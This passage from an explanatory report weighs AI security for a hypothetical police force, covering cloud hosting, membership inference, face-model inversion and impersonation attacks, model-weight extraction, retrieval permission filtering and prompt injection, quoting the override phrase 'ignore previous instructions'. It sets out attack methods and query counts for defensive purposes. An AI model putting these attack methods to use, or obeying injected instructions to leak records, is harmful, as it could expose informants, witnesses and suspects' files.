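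Confidential computing narrows the gap. The processor sets aside a protected area, decrypts data only there and encrypts the area's memory, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. Before sending a question, Marlshire's application requests a signed report from the chip on the software running in the protected area. If the report matches a version Marlshire has approved, the application encrypts the question with a key that only the protected area can use. If the supplier secretly added a program to copy questions, the report would change and the application should send nothing.

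This makes it much harder for the supplier's staff to read questions, but Marlshire has to trust the chip maker and check the approved software properly. If that software writes questions to a log, they can leak even when the chip works as designed. Two customers might also use the same model inside the same protected area and share a cache. Researchers have broken some designs through side channels or by tampering with the hardware. The police guideline doesn't cover confidential computing, so a force that wanted to rely on it would have to justify that in its own risk assessment.

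### Can a foreign government demand the data?

The CLOUD Act, an American law from 2018, allows US authorities with a valid legal order to obtain data from companies under US jurisdiction, even if the companies store it abroad. Choosing a London data centre therefore doesn't remove the risk. American intelligence agencies can also collect data covertly, without the supplier's help, under a presidential order, Executive Order 12333. A contract that obliges the supplier to tell Marlshire about official requests wouldn't help in that case.

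Computer Weekly's *Police cloud project raises data protection concerns despite legal reforms* sets out the critics' case when nine forces were planning a £100 million replacement for their shared records system. Owen Sayers, a security consultant, argued that police use of the large American cloud services was unlawful even if US officials never requested any data. British law required forces to justify each transfer of personal data abroad, and Microsoft had told the Scottish Police Authority that approving transfers individually "cannot be operationalised". Microsoft also admitted that it could not guarantee the sovereignty of British police data on its public cloud. The data protection regulator had received 148 notifications of transfers in five years, while Sayers would have expected tens of thousands.

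Mariano delli Santi of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights charity, suggested using suppliers outside US jurisdiction. He also worried about forces becoming dependent on one supplier. The government replied that police data processing must put security first, and that forces had measures to reduce the risks from foreign-owned suppliers.

Police Digital Service took advice from two barristers and reached the opposite conclusion from Sayers. It argues that a handful of American companies own most cloud infrastructure, so barring police from it would leave them with old systems that carry their own risks. It calls a reading of the law with that result "disproportionate, absurd and unworkable". It also argues that the rules are inconsistent, because Britain's decision that certain American companies adequately protect ordinary personal data doesn't cover law enforcement data, even when the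 same company holds both on the same platform.

The law has since moved towards the police position. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, forces no longer have to notify the regulator when they send data, with appropriate safeguards, to a foreign supplier working on their behalf. This weakens Sayers's argument about missing notifications. Forces must still show that the transfer is necessary and assess how well the other country protects people's rights.

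Police Digital Service makes a good case for cloud services in general, but a less convincing one for AI. For each service, a force must show that no viable alternative, either outside the cloud or in a purely British cloud, offers the same essential capabilities. If an open-weight model on a local server summarises burglary files well enough, Marlshire will struggle to show that it needs an American cloud service. Police Digital Service also reassures forces that legal challenges are unlikely, partly because a claimant would need to have suffered harm. But an informant whose name reached a foreign agency might never find out, so a lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that informants are safe.

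For the summariser, short retention may help more than keys held by the force. A supplier can't hand over last month's questions if it never stored them, although a government might be able to order it to start recording new ones.

### Organisations that host their own models

*Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the Department for Business and Trade set up its own models. The department was worried that public AI tools might expose trade negotiations or data about businesses. Its analysts wanted to extract data from long documents, sort free trade agreements by topic and analyse thousands of consultation responses. Some teams already ran open models on ordinary processors, but those processors were too slow for the more powerful models.

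The department put open models on SageMaker, an AWS service for running AI, inside a private network with no connection to the public internet. Only authorised users can reach the network. The team wrote a small software package so that analysts could use the models without learning the details of the AWS system. A trial with 15 people produced positive feedback and no critical problems.

This design gives the department control over which model it runs and where the text goes, but it still rents the machines from Amazon. It therefore keeps some of the supplier risk and remains exposed to the CLOUD Act. A trial with fifteen friendly users also can't show how the system would cope with a determined attacker or with several thousand officers using it at once. Lambert names cost as one of the biggest challenges. The department shares the hardware between teams and tries to fit larger models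 onto smaller machines, measuring how much performance the models lose.

According to Algorithm Register's *Police GPT* (2026), an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, Dutch police officers have used an internal chatbot called PolitieGPT since May 2026. It runs an open model on the police's own infrastructure. The model has had no extra training on police data and can't search the internet, but it can retrieve internal policies and show where an answer came from. Officers must complete training before they get access, and the system records every question.

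PolitieGPT would close most of the routes in the table, but the Dutch police do not intend it for data covered by their police data law. Officers use it for internal documents, not criminal records. The register gives no reason for this restriction. According to the register, the police are still strengthening the system's security. South Yorkshire, by contrast, tested case files on a commercial model in a rented tenancy. Whether a force is comfortable putting case files into a chatbot evidently depends on more than whether it owns the hardware.

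No published account covered here describes a British force running a language model on case files on its own hardware. In a related project, Avon and Somerset Police built several AI tools on one IBM platform, Watsonx, instead of buying a separate product for each task. Police STAR Fund's *A generative AI platform for policing* reports that the platform classified low-level crimes with over 96% accuracy and extracted useful management information from 44,700 recorded calls. The project team still wanted more evidence on long-term cost before anyone invested. Police software suppliers are also adding AI to their existing products, which may leave fewer uses for a force's own platform.

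### The cost of an idle server

A server costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle, so the price of an answer depends on how much of its capacity the force uses:

cost per answer = hourly cost ÷ (hourly capacity × utilisation)

Suppose, for illustration, that a server costs £10 an hour and can produce 1,000 answers an hour. If detectives use all of its capacity, each answer costs 1p. If they use only 5%, the £10 pays for 50 answers, so each costs 20p.

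Full use is unlikely. Even if detectives kept the server completely busy for 40 of the week's 168 hours, utilisation would be about 24% and an answer would cost about 4p. If a shared service charged 2p an answer, Marlshire's server would be cheaper only above 50% utilisation. Marlshire could switch off a rented server at night, but officers on night shifts would then be unable to use it.

Staff may cost more than the machine. At 5% utilisation, the server produces 438,000 answers a year and costs £87,600 to run. One engineer at £60,000 a year would add nearly 14p to each answer. Watching the system day and night takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. Five people at that salary would bring the total to £387,600 a year, or nearly 90p an answer. Marlshire would probably give the job to its existing security team, which would then have less time for its other work.

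A force that hosts its own model also has to choose, test and install each new version, and the best commercial models usually aren't available to download. One advantage is that the model changes only when the force changes it, so an officer can tell a court exactly which version produced a summary. But the serving software around the model needs security fixes quickly, and a force that is slow to install new models may be slow to install these fixes too.

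### The case for a well-run shared service

If five forces like Marlshire shared the server and the five-person team, utilisation would rise to 25% and the total cost per answer would fall from nearly 90p to about 18p. The forces could also afford specialists that none of them could hire alone. When researchers publish a flaw in the serving software, the shared team could fix it once for everybody, whereas five forces working separately would each have to notice and repair it, and the slowest might take months.

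The disadvantage of a joint service is that one mistake can expose all five forces, as happened to Netsential's customers in BlueLeaks. It also reopens the routes by which one force's data could reach another, including the cache. The team would need to give each force a separate cache, document index and log, and pay outside specialists to try to get from one force's data to another's. Each force could still hold the encryption keys to its own stored files.

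Forces already use shared infrastructure for AI. Humberside Police tested Cecil, an assistant that gives officers guidance on operational decisions. Think Digital Partners' *AI assistant Cecil could save police 23,000 hours a year, trial finds* (2025) reports that Cecil's supplier hosts the underlying platform in the "AWS UK Police Assured Landing Zone", a cloud environment for police work. PoliceAI's testing could make such services safer. The National Police Chiefs' Council says in *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* that every force will be able to use the products that meet the centre's standards. If those standards included separation between customers, 43 forces would not each have to ask a supplier the same questions and judge the answers alone.

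For most of Marlshire's case files, a well-run shared service is probably safer than a server that a small team looks after between other jobs. But few officers need to search informant records, so a small model on a separate server could be enough for those, and the force might think even 90p an answer worth paying to keep informants' names away from an outside supplier.

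## What can an attacker learn from a model's scores and repeated answers?

Marlshire can't block questions to its own AI systems, because the systems exist to answer them. Anyone with permission to ask, or with a stolen account, can collect answers even if the force has divided its network well and shares its model with nobody. An attacker who chooses questions carefully may learn whether a record was in the training data, reconstruct a face, copy part of the model, or find a picture that the model misreads.

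### Was this record in the training data?

An attacker can use membership inference to test whether a model was trained on a particular record. The attacker needs a copy of the record and a way to query the model. For example, a police force might train a model on informants' reports to sort new ones by urgency. A gang might then find a note on a member's phone that reads like one of these reports. If the gang could show that the model had been trained on the note, it would know that the police had received it.

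The attack works because models often respond more confidently to records they trained on. The attacker compares how likely the model's answer would be in each case:

likelihood ratio = P(answer, if the record was in training) ÷ P(answer, if it was not)

To estimate the two probabilities, the attacker can train practice models on similar data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), an early paper on the subject, also trained a second model to recognise the difference, and tested this on models from commercial providers, including Google.

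Suppose the gang trains 50 practice models with the note and 50 without it. Forty of the first group give an answer as confident as the police model's, but only ten of the second group do, so the ratio is 4. If the gang already thought there was a 50% chance that the member was an informant, that chance rises to 80%. If it had picked the member at random and put the chance at 1%, it rises only to about 4%. The attack is therefore better at confirming a strong suspicion than at finding informants among hundreds of people.

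Early attacks used confidence scores to infer whether a record was in a model's training data, but Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* that the final label can be enough. They made small changes to a record, such as shifting a picture or adding random noise, until the model's label changed. A model usually keeps its label through larger changes if it trained on the record, so the size of the change can replace the missing score. On a standard set of small photographs, an attack using scores was correct 88.1% of the time, and the main label-only attack was correct 88.0% of the time.

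These models were easy targets. Even a crude attack, which guesses that a picture was in training whenever the model labels it correctly, was right 83.5% of the time. The accuracy of that attack is:

½ + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) ÷ 2

The model must therefore have been 67 percentage points more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones, which would be a poor result for a working police system. Half the records used to test the attack were in the training data, whereas a real attacker might be looking for a handful among thousands. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks of this kind typically need many queries and do poorly at identifying training records when false alarms must be kept rare. These limits may not protect anyone from a gang that is willing to act on a false alarm.

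Forces that train no models, such as Avon and Somerset, don't face this attack on their own records. An attacker could learn more from a fine-tuned model shared by several forces if it had memorised some of its training data.

### Reconstructing a face

In model inversion, an attacker tries to recover what a person looks like, and usually needs detailed scores and many queries to do it. At Marlshire, an administrator who could compare pictures with a custody record but couldn't open the record might try to rebuild the face from the scores.

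In the best-known experiment, described in the 2015 paper *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked face recognition models trained to identify 40 people. They began with a blank image and a person's name, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's score for that name. Online workers tried to match each resulting image to one of five photographs or say that the person was not there. With the simplest of the three models, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% of the time when the person was among the five.

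In the main experiment, the attacker could inspect the model's weights. When the attacker could see only the scores, the attack on the simplest model took about a minute, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that each attack on the other two would take 50 to 80 days.

Face search now generally uses a model to turn each face into a template, which is a list of numbers. The service then compares templates to see how similar two faces are. Marlshire can add a custody photograph without retraining the model, so the photograph need not affect the model's weights. In that case, the attacker targets the stored template.

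*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes how to reconstruct a face from similarity scores alone. The method needs fine-grained scores and about 40,000 queries for each face, so strict query limits could make it impractical. An attacker who steals the templates does not need to query the system. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) reports that faces reconstructed from templates could get past other face recognition systems, and that the more accurate models were more vulnerable. Marlshire should protect its templates as carefully as the photographs, and should not assume that a more accurate model will keep them safer.

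Published success rates for inversion may be too high. Researchers usually count a reconstruction as successful if a second model recognises the person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reassessed 27 attack set-ups using an AI model that can compare images more generally, and found that many supposed successes did not look like the person. In one test, a second face recognition model accepted 89% of these failed reconstructions as the target, but fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of other people.

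*DiffMI* (2025) defends checking reconstructions on face recognition models that the attacker did not use, because a match there shows that the image could fool several systems. This is a sensible test of whether someone could get through a face-recognition door, but a weaker test of whether a gang could recognise a protected witness in the street. The findings of Ho and colleagues are more relevant to the witness's risk.

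### Copying the model

Model extraction lets an attacker experiment privately on a copy of a model. A criminal with a copy of Marlshire's face-matching model could try disguises at home, and the force would have no log of the attempts. An attacker needs many questions and answers to copy a model's general behaviour, and usually needs detailed numerical output to recover its weights.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). This layer converts a list of internal numbers into a score for every token the model could write next. A model might compute 100,000 scores from only 2,048 internal numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

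The researchers sent random prompts and collected the scores. At first, each set of scores contained new information. Once they had as many sets as the model had internal numbers, they could calculate every further set by combining earlier ones. The number of sets needed to reach this point showed the size of the layer, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. From the same scores they calculated the layer's weights, apart from a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the answers.

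OpenAI gave the researchers permission and confirmed the sizes. The researchers estimated that recovering the last layer of one version of GPT-3.5 would cost less than $2,000, but they did not carry out that attack. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered. Other researchers have recovered other parts of models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions two, the method a service uses to choose each word and the prompts used to adapt a model. None of this amounts to copying a whole commercial language model. Stealing the general-purpose weights of Marlshire's rented summariser would mostly harm the supplier. A criminal may not need to copy the face search model, because good face recognition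 models are free to download.

### Finding a picture that the model misreads

A wanted person might look for a disguise that face search fails to match. A corrupt officer might look for a picture that matches an innocent man, then submit it as a still from a shop camera. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government, uses the term evasion for attacks that change the input, but not the model, to produce a wrong answer. The attacker must be able to submit pictures and see at least whether they match.

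*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that fooled Amazon's Rekognition service using only 100 scores for each target. The researchers set the match threshold at 99 out of 100, in line with Amazon's advice for law enforcement. On a standard collection of photographs, 92.8% of their artificial faces passed as the target. When they reran an earlier attack with the same number of queries, it succeeded 0.33% of the time.

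The attack uses a free face recognition model as a stand-in for Amazon's. The researchers submit 100 prepared faces, whose templates they know from the stand-in, and receive a score for each one against the hidden target. After converting the scores to Amazon's likely measure of similarity, they have 100 equations:

score = similarity between the prepared template and the target's template + error

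This is a little like locating a phone from its distance to several masts. The equations give an estimate of the target's template, which another network turns into a picture. The error arises because Amazon's model and the stand-in arrange faces slightly differently, but well-trained face models are similar enough for the attack to work. Kim and colleagues used several techniques to reduce the error.

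The pictures did not look much like their targets, so an officer who compared one with the custody photograph should notice the difference. The researchers also sent their images directly to Amazon, whereas a printed picture held up to a camera might fail, especially if the system checks for a live face. Marlshire would be most at risk if an officer accepted a high score without comparing the two faces properly.

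Even accept-or-reject answers can help an attacker. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, considered an attacker with five to 30 attempts to pass as an unknown person. The attacker first spent up to $100 querying the commercial service that the target system used. The results helped identify artificial faces, known as MasterFaces, that were likely to match many people.

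If a system wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers, 30 random attempts have about a 0.03% chance of success. At this error rate, Paik and colleagues multiplied the chance of success by up to 9.5. Even if that applied to all 30 attempts, the total chance would be below 0.3%. The risk is small for one door to one police store, but larger if someone can try thousands of accounts. It also gives forces a reason not to name their face recognition supplier, although contract notices may reveal the name.

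### How much can 100 answers carry?

Information theory gives an upper limit on what an attacker can learn from a score. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both possibilities are equally likely. An answer with *n* possible values can carry at most log₂(*n*) bits.

If Marlshire shows scores from 0.00 to 100.00, each score can take 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 13.3 bits of information. The table compares this with less detailed answers, assuming the force allows 100 queries a day and returns one value per query.

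| What the user sees | Possible values | Maximum bits per answer | Maximum bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score to two decimal places | 10,001 | 13.3 | 1,329 |
| Whole-number score | 101 | 6.7 | 666 |
| Score rounded to the nearest ten | 11 | 3.5 | 346 |
| Match or no match | 2 | 1 | 100 |

Two detailed scores can distinguish about 100 million possibilities, more than the population of the UK. It would take 27 yes-or-no answers to do the same. Real answers usually carry much less information than the maximum because some are far more common than others. If only one search in 1,000 produces a match, each answer carries about 0.01 bits on average.

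These figures limit how much information an attacker can get, but the harm depends on what that information is. A wanted man who persuades a corrupt officer to check his photograph against tomorrow's watchlist needs only one answer to know whether to stay at home. By contrast, hundreds of bits about the background of a custody photograph might be useless to anyone.

Even if Marlshire hides the scores, the names returned by a face search still give an attacker information. An ordered list of ten people from a collection of 100,000 photographs can carry up to 166 bits. The order also shows the attacker whether a change to the picture moved the target up or down the list.

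### Which defences work if the attacker sees only the label?

OWASP's controls for AI systems include obscuring confidence scores, limiting queries and monitoring. All three can make an attack harder, but some attacks work without confidence scores.

**Removing or rounding scores.** Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding scores to the nearest 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to stop their own attack from producing a recognisable face. The attack relied on seeing how a tiny change to the picture altered the score, and rounding hid those differences. They did not test an attacker who adapted to the defence. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) later reported that rounding did not stop an attack that generates many different faces and develops the most promising ones. Such an attack can make progress with larger, less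 frequent changes in the score.

Removing scores completely would take away the numbers that Kim and colleagues' equations need, though they point out that a developer might still see the raw scores inside the system. Membership inference also remains possible without scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a defence called MemGuard, which disguises the scores but never changes the label. On a set of location records, it reduced the accuracy of a score-based attack from 92.6% to 50%, no better than guessing. The label-only attack was right 89.2% of the time with or without MemGuard.

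Hiding probabilities can also make model extraction harder without preventing it. OpenAI's service let customers make a chosen token more or less likely. An attacker who couldn't see any probabilities could raise this setting until the token became the model's first choice, then work out the hidden score from the size of the adjustment. The best version of this method needed about 3.7 queries per score, roughly 15 times as many as the 0.25 needed by the best attack with probabilities. Removing the setting, or replacing it with a simple list of banned words, would have been more effective than hiding the probabilities.

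**Returning fewer candidates** reveals less about people unrelated to the search. It may also disrupt the attack on Rekognition, which needs a score for the same target from every prepared face. If Marlshire returns only the three closest people, the target will probably be missing from most lists. This protection disappears if the attacker can compare a picture directly with one chosen record, so Marlshire should restrict that function separately. Even a single name may be enough for an attacker who needs only a label.

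**Query limits.** The published attacks need very different numbers of questions. This table shows how long each would take at 100 questions a day.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasterFaces, from Paik and colleagues | Accept or reject | Up to 30 attempts | Less than a day |
| Face impersonation, from Kim and colleagues | Scores | 100 per target | One day |
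| Membership inference, from Choquette-Choo and colleagues | Label | About 2,500 per record | 25 days |
| Face reconstruction in eigenface space | Scores | About 40,000 per face | 400 days |
| Last layer of OpenAI's ada, from Carlini and colleagues | Token probabilities | Under 20 million | Up to about 550 years |

The first row excludes the attacker's queries to a commercial service, which the target can't limit. A cap of 100 queries a day would make the last two attacks impractical but hardly affect the first two. Lowering the cap to ten would extend the attack on Rekognition to ten days, though it might also stop a detective from working through footage of a riot. HITRUST, an organisation that sets security requirements and assesses companies against them, requires limits on the rate and total number of queries a user can make in a given period. Marlshire could also limit how often one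 account receives scores for the same custody record, since few investigations need 50 comparisons with one person.

Attackers can get round a limit on each user's queries by using several accounts, which is easy on a public website but harder on a police system that ties each account to a member of staff. Even without extra accounts, Choquette-Choo and colleagues beat the crude membership attack by four percentage points with fewer than 100 queries.

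A monitoring system could look for the recognisable query patterns that some attacks leave. Many older face attacks choose each picture according to the previous score, and the label-only membership attack sends hundreds or thousands of slightly altered copies of one record. The 100 faces in the attack on Rekognition are harder to spot because the attacker prepares them all in advance and can submit them in any order over several weeks.

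Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade systems that detect malicious queries. Marlshire has one advantage over a commercial service because it can require a case number for every search. A supervisor could then ask why a burglary case needed 100 pictures of people who do not exist. MasterFaces would be harder to detect, since a few failed attempts at a door would not look suspicious.

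Adding random noise makes each score less exact, but an attacker may be able to average it out. If the typical error is five points and each answer has fresh noise, the average of 100 answers has a typical error of half a point. Giving the same noisy answer to a repeated question helps, but an attacker can get around this by making tiny changes to the picture.

Differential privacy is a stricter approach, which adds carefully measured randomness and limits how much any one record can affect the result. In its simplest form, for any possible result,

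P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same limit applies if the two cases are swapped, and it directly caps the likelihood ratio that the gang used earlier. If ε is 0.1, the ratio can't exceed about 1.1, so even a perfect attack would reveal very little. If ε is 1, the maximum is about 2.7. The guarantee weakens with each new noisy answer about the same private data. After 100 answers with an ε of 0.1 each, the basic calculation gives a total ε of 10 and a maximum ratio of about 22,000.

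A developer can instead apply differential privacy during training. Its guarantee covers everything the finished model produces, however many questions people ask and whether or not the model reveals its scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differential privacy and a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced membership inference, including for unusual records.

Both defences made the models less accurate. To get close to normal accuracy with differential privacy alone, the researchers had to let ε rise above 100, where the maximum ratio has at least 44 digits and the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. They got better results by taking a model already trained on public data and training it further on the private records with differential privacy. A force that wants to train on case files should try this approach first.

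Differential privacy in training would not protect Marlshire's custody photographs, because face search looks them up after training. Applying a strong guarantee to the search itself would defeat the purpose of searching, because the answer would have to be almost the same whether or not the suspect's photograph was in the collection.

A different kind of face model may offer better protection. Kim and colleagues' attack succeeded 0.13% of the time against a model that arranged faces less like their stand-in, compared with 85% and 89% for two models of the same general design. They set the threshold so that one in a million pairs of strangers would match. The result is promising, but an attacker might find a better stand-in, and Marlshire would still need to check how well the model recognises real suspects.

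### Scores as evidence

Hiding scores can make an investigation less reliable. Amazon's default threshold is 80, well below its recommendation for police, so a detective who sees only the word "match" can't tell whether the score was 81 or 99. The other candidates' scores matter too, because a score of 96 is less persuasive if the next person on the list has 95.

Scores can also mislead people who don't know how to interpret them. A score of 99 is a position on the supplier's own scale, not a 99% chance that the two pictures show the same person. Amazon does not publish the formula it uses to calculate scores. Searching a larger collection also tends to produce more false matches. If a system wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers, a search through 100,000 photographs will produce one false match on average, even when the right person isn't there.

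A defendant may need these details to contest a match. In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. A low score might do so, as might a second candidate who scored almost as high and lived near the crime scene. In the attack on Rekognition, some of the artificial faces scored higher than a genuine second photograph of the same person, so a defence expert might want to examine the original image for signs of tampering even if the score was high.

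Attackers and defendants need different information, which reduces the conflict between secrecy and a fair trial. The attack on Rekognition needs dozens of answers to questions the attacker chooses, and at a threshold of 99 it rarely worked with fewer than about 50. A defendant mainly needs a full account of one search that the police chose. Marlshire could show detectives a broad score band while keeping the exact scores, the submitted picture, the full candidate list, the threshold and the model version in a protected record. Disclosing that record in one case would help an attacker very little.

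Access could then depend on a person's role. A detective would see a short list with score bands and would have to compare the faces. A trained face examiner could open the exact scores for searches linked to a case. The defence expert would receive the complete record of the disputed search, with the names of uninvolved people removed unless they mattered to the case. Developers would normally work with test photographs and have no access to live scores. Nobody would need face-search scores on the public website.

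Role-based access does not stop a corrupt examiner, so Marlshire would still need to log who opened the scores and have somebody else review the log. It also doesn't settle how the defence can test the system. An expert might reasonably ask to run thousands of comparisons to find out how often the model confuses people who look like the defendant, but an attacker would want the same access. Marlshire could let the expert use an isolated copy that contains volunteers' photographs and has no connection to custody records. The results might be too favourable if the volunteers' photographs were clearer than a typical still from a shop camera, so the test set would need some poor-quality images.

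The supplier might object to independent testing, citing commercial secrecy. Marlshire should settle this in the contract before it buys the system, because it will have little bargaining power once a trial has started. If the force can't explain a match without revealing something it must protect, it may have to treat the match only as a lead and prove the person's identity another way.

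## How can an assistant connected to police records be kept from revealing too much?

A face search returns names and scores, so Marlshire can decide in advance what each answer will contain, but a language model writes free text and can repeat, paraphrase or hint at anything in its prompt. When the summariser searches case files, passages from those files go into the prompt. Some assistants also use tools, which are functions for looking something up or taking an action, and the results go into the prompt too.

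### What an answer can give away

| What the answer reveals | Example at Marlshire | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted record | A protected witness's address | To find the witness, with no break-in |
| The existence of an investigation | "You do not have permission to open that case" | To warn the suspect |
| Standing instructions | The list of topics the summariser should avoid | To work out which wording might get round them |
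| Names of internal systems | The server that holds custody records | To find the right machine after breaking in |
| Software versions | The release number of the index software | To look up its published flaws |
| Error details | A failed database query | To learn how the database is arranged |
| Available tools | A function that emails case summaries | To plan a prompt injection |

The technical details help someone plan a break-in, and version numbers may be the most immediately useful. An attacker who knows the software version can choose a flaw in that version instead of trying one attack after another and risking setting off an alarm.

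Hiding these details slows an attack but doesn't fix any flaws. Marlshire should also assume that a persistent user will eventually extract the assistant's standing instructions, so they should never contain a password or a suspect's name. Protecting the restricted records matters most because a force can replace outdated software but can't undo the leak of an informant's name to a gang.

### One question about a sealed case

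Suppose Marlshire has sealed an investigation into a drugs gang so that only eight officers can open its files. A burglary detective who is not one of the eight asks the summariser what the force knows about a man called Reeve. Reeve appears in two burglary files, which the detective may open, and in an informant's report in the sealed case.

Marlshire could have the application search every file, put all three documents into the prompt and add an instruction not to reveal sealed material to outsiders. The model might follow the instruction, but it might also mention that Reeve is of interest in another matter, or reveal the sealed material when the detective rephrases the question.

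Permission filtering keeps the informant's report out of the prompt. Each passage in the index is labelled with who may open its source file. The index uses the detective's sign-in to search only the passages that the detective may open. Before adding a passage to the prompt, the application checks with the records system that the permission is still valid. The model receives only the burglary files, so it cannot reveal the report, however the question is worded.

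The filter should run during the search. If the index picked the ten closest passages and then discarded seven sealed ones, the detective would get an answer based on only three, even if open files contained other relevant passages.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, compared the two approaches on nine model set-ups, using trade documents with some confidential fields. When only an instruction protected the fields, the confidential values reached the model in all 439 runs. The model then revealed them in 56 of the 219 runs in which they were requested, and in five of the other 220. When ordinary software removed the fields first, nothing leaked. The models completed 219 of the 220 ordinary tasks either way, so removing the fields did not make the assistant less useful.

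An assistant can reveal confidential information even when it refuses a request. In a separate set of 895 runs, Lee and Lee found 52 leaks, 27 of which were refusals that quoted the confidential value. For instance, an assistant might tell the detective that it can't discuss the informant's report about Reeve.

When a confidential value appeared outside the fields named for removal, the software let it through in all seven cases. This weakness matters for police records because case files are full of free text. If a sergeant writes "source says Reeve is away on Friday" in an open burglary file, a permission filter will pass the note to anyone allowed to read that file.

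Labels also go out of date. Lee and Lee found that a system that checked permission for every action detected a withdrawn permission within 34 milliseconds. One that stored each decision for five seconds allowed 99 more actions. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter for the summariser, but if Marlshire updated its index labels overnight, a newly sealed case could stay accessible all day.

Deleting passages from the index may not be enough either. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems. It describes work showing that one common type of index, until it is rebuilt, keeps deleted entries in a form that an attacker can turn back into text. Marlshire should therefore rebuild its index after sealing a case, in case an intruder later copies it.

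### "Access denied" and "nothing found"

If a corrupt detective asks about his brother-in-law and the summariser returns "access denied", he learns that the force has a sealed file on the man, which may be all he wanted to know. He would learn much less from "nothing found". *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes the "access denied" reply as a side channel and proposes that "withheld" and "unknown" should look identical to the user.

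The safest wording, such as "I found nothing in the files you can open", is the same whether no relevant file exists or one exists that the user can't open. The rest of the answer must match too. Reporting that the summariser searched 14 documents and used 12 would reveal that restricted files exist, and a noticeably slower reply might too.

This secrecy can put officers at risk. A patrol officer who asks about an address and sees "nothing found" may go there alone, unaware that a sealed file describes a man with a gun. *Contextual Candour* (2026) proposes graduated disclosure, in which a model adjusts how much detail it gives to the user's clearance. The officer might learn that two officers should attend, but not why. The method substantially reduced leaks in business and medical tests, though the test data was synthetic or adapted and other language models were used to score the results.

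A model needs the whole secret in its prompt to write a vague version of it, so a mistake could still release the secret. Marlshire would do better to have the team responsible for the sealed file write a short warning and store it as a separate document that patrol officers may open. The system could also silently alert that team whenever an outsider's search matches a sealed file. The team could then contact an officer who had a good reason to search, or investigate one who didn't.

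An attacker who already has a document can test whether the police have it too. *E-MIA* (2026) explains that someone can infer this from questions and answers alone, by asking about details that only that document contains. This resembles membership inference, but it targets the document store rather than a model's training data, so a force that has never trained a model is still exposed. Permission filtering limits the test to documents the person asking is allowed to open.

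### How harmless answers can identify an informant

Suppose Marlshire raids a warehouse after a tip from an informant. Twelve members of the gang knew about the warehouse. A corrupt officer, working for the gang, asks the summariser when the force first recorded the address. The answer is 3 March, when only five of the twelve knew about it. The officer then asks why the search team brought cutting equipment, and learns that a briefing mentioned a steel inner door. Only two of the five had been inside. Finally, the officer asks when the investigation stopped receiving new information. The gap ran from 10 to 24 April, when one of the two was in hospital, which suggests that this member was the informant.

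The gang now has a strong suspect, though no answer contained a name. Each fact came from an ordinary log or briefing that many detectives are allowed to read, so a filter that checks documents one at a time would allow all three answers. The officer could have found the same facts by hand, but using the summariser is much quicker. *Permit* (2026) likewise warns that a model can leak information by recombining what it has read, even when documents are filtered and answers are redacted.

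Query limits hardly help when someone needs only three questions to identify an informant. Marlshire could instead treat any document based on an informant's report as equally sensitive until a trained officer has removed clues to the informant's identity. This would take time, and detectives would complain about missing details. The extra review might be reasonable for informant cases but excessive for shoplifting.

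### Prompt injection and the NCSC's position

Permission filtering, like a firewall, lets a suspect's hostile message through, because the detective is allowed to open it as evidence. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that permission filtering also lets through instructions that attackers plant in low-classification documents.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent this by sending the database its command and the user's text separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from everything in the prompt. He therefore thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

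An instruction such as "never reveal sealed cases" is only text in the prompt, so it can make disclosure less likely but can't rule it out the way an access rule in ordinary software can. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. He is wary of filters that look for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can always reword them.

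He also passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Taken literally, this would make the summariser useless, because it has to read suspects' messages and suspects have no right to see case files. Marlshire can follow the spirit of the rule by giving the summariser no means to send or change anything. A hostile message could still distort the summary, perhaps by getting the model to leave out a name, but the summary would go only to a detective who is allowed to open all the documents it is based on.

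Newer models are harder to fool. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026) tested documents containing forged signs of authority, such as a fake official label. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, but some still led to disclosures. Clearly marking document text as data reduced or eliminated the leaks in several settings. This is worth doing, but it isn't reliable enough to protect information that could get an informant killed.

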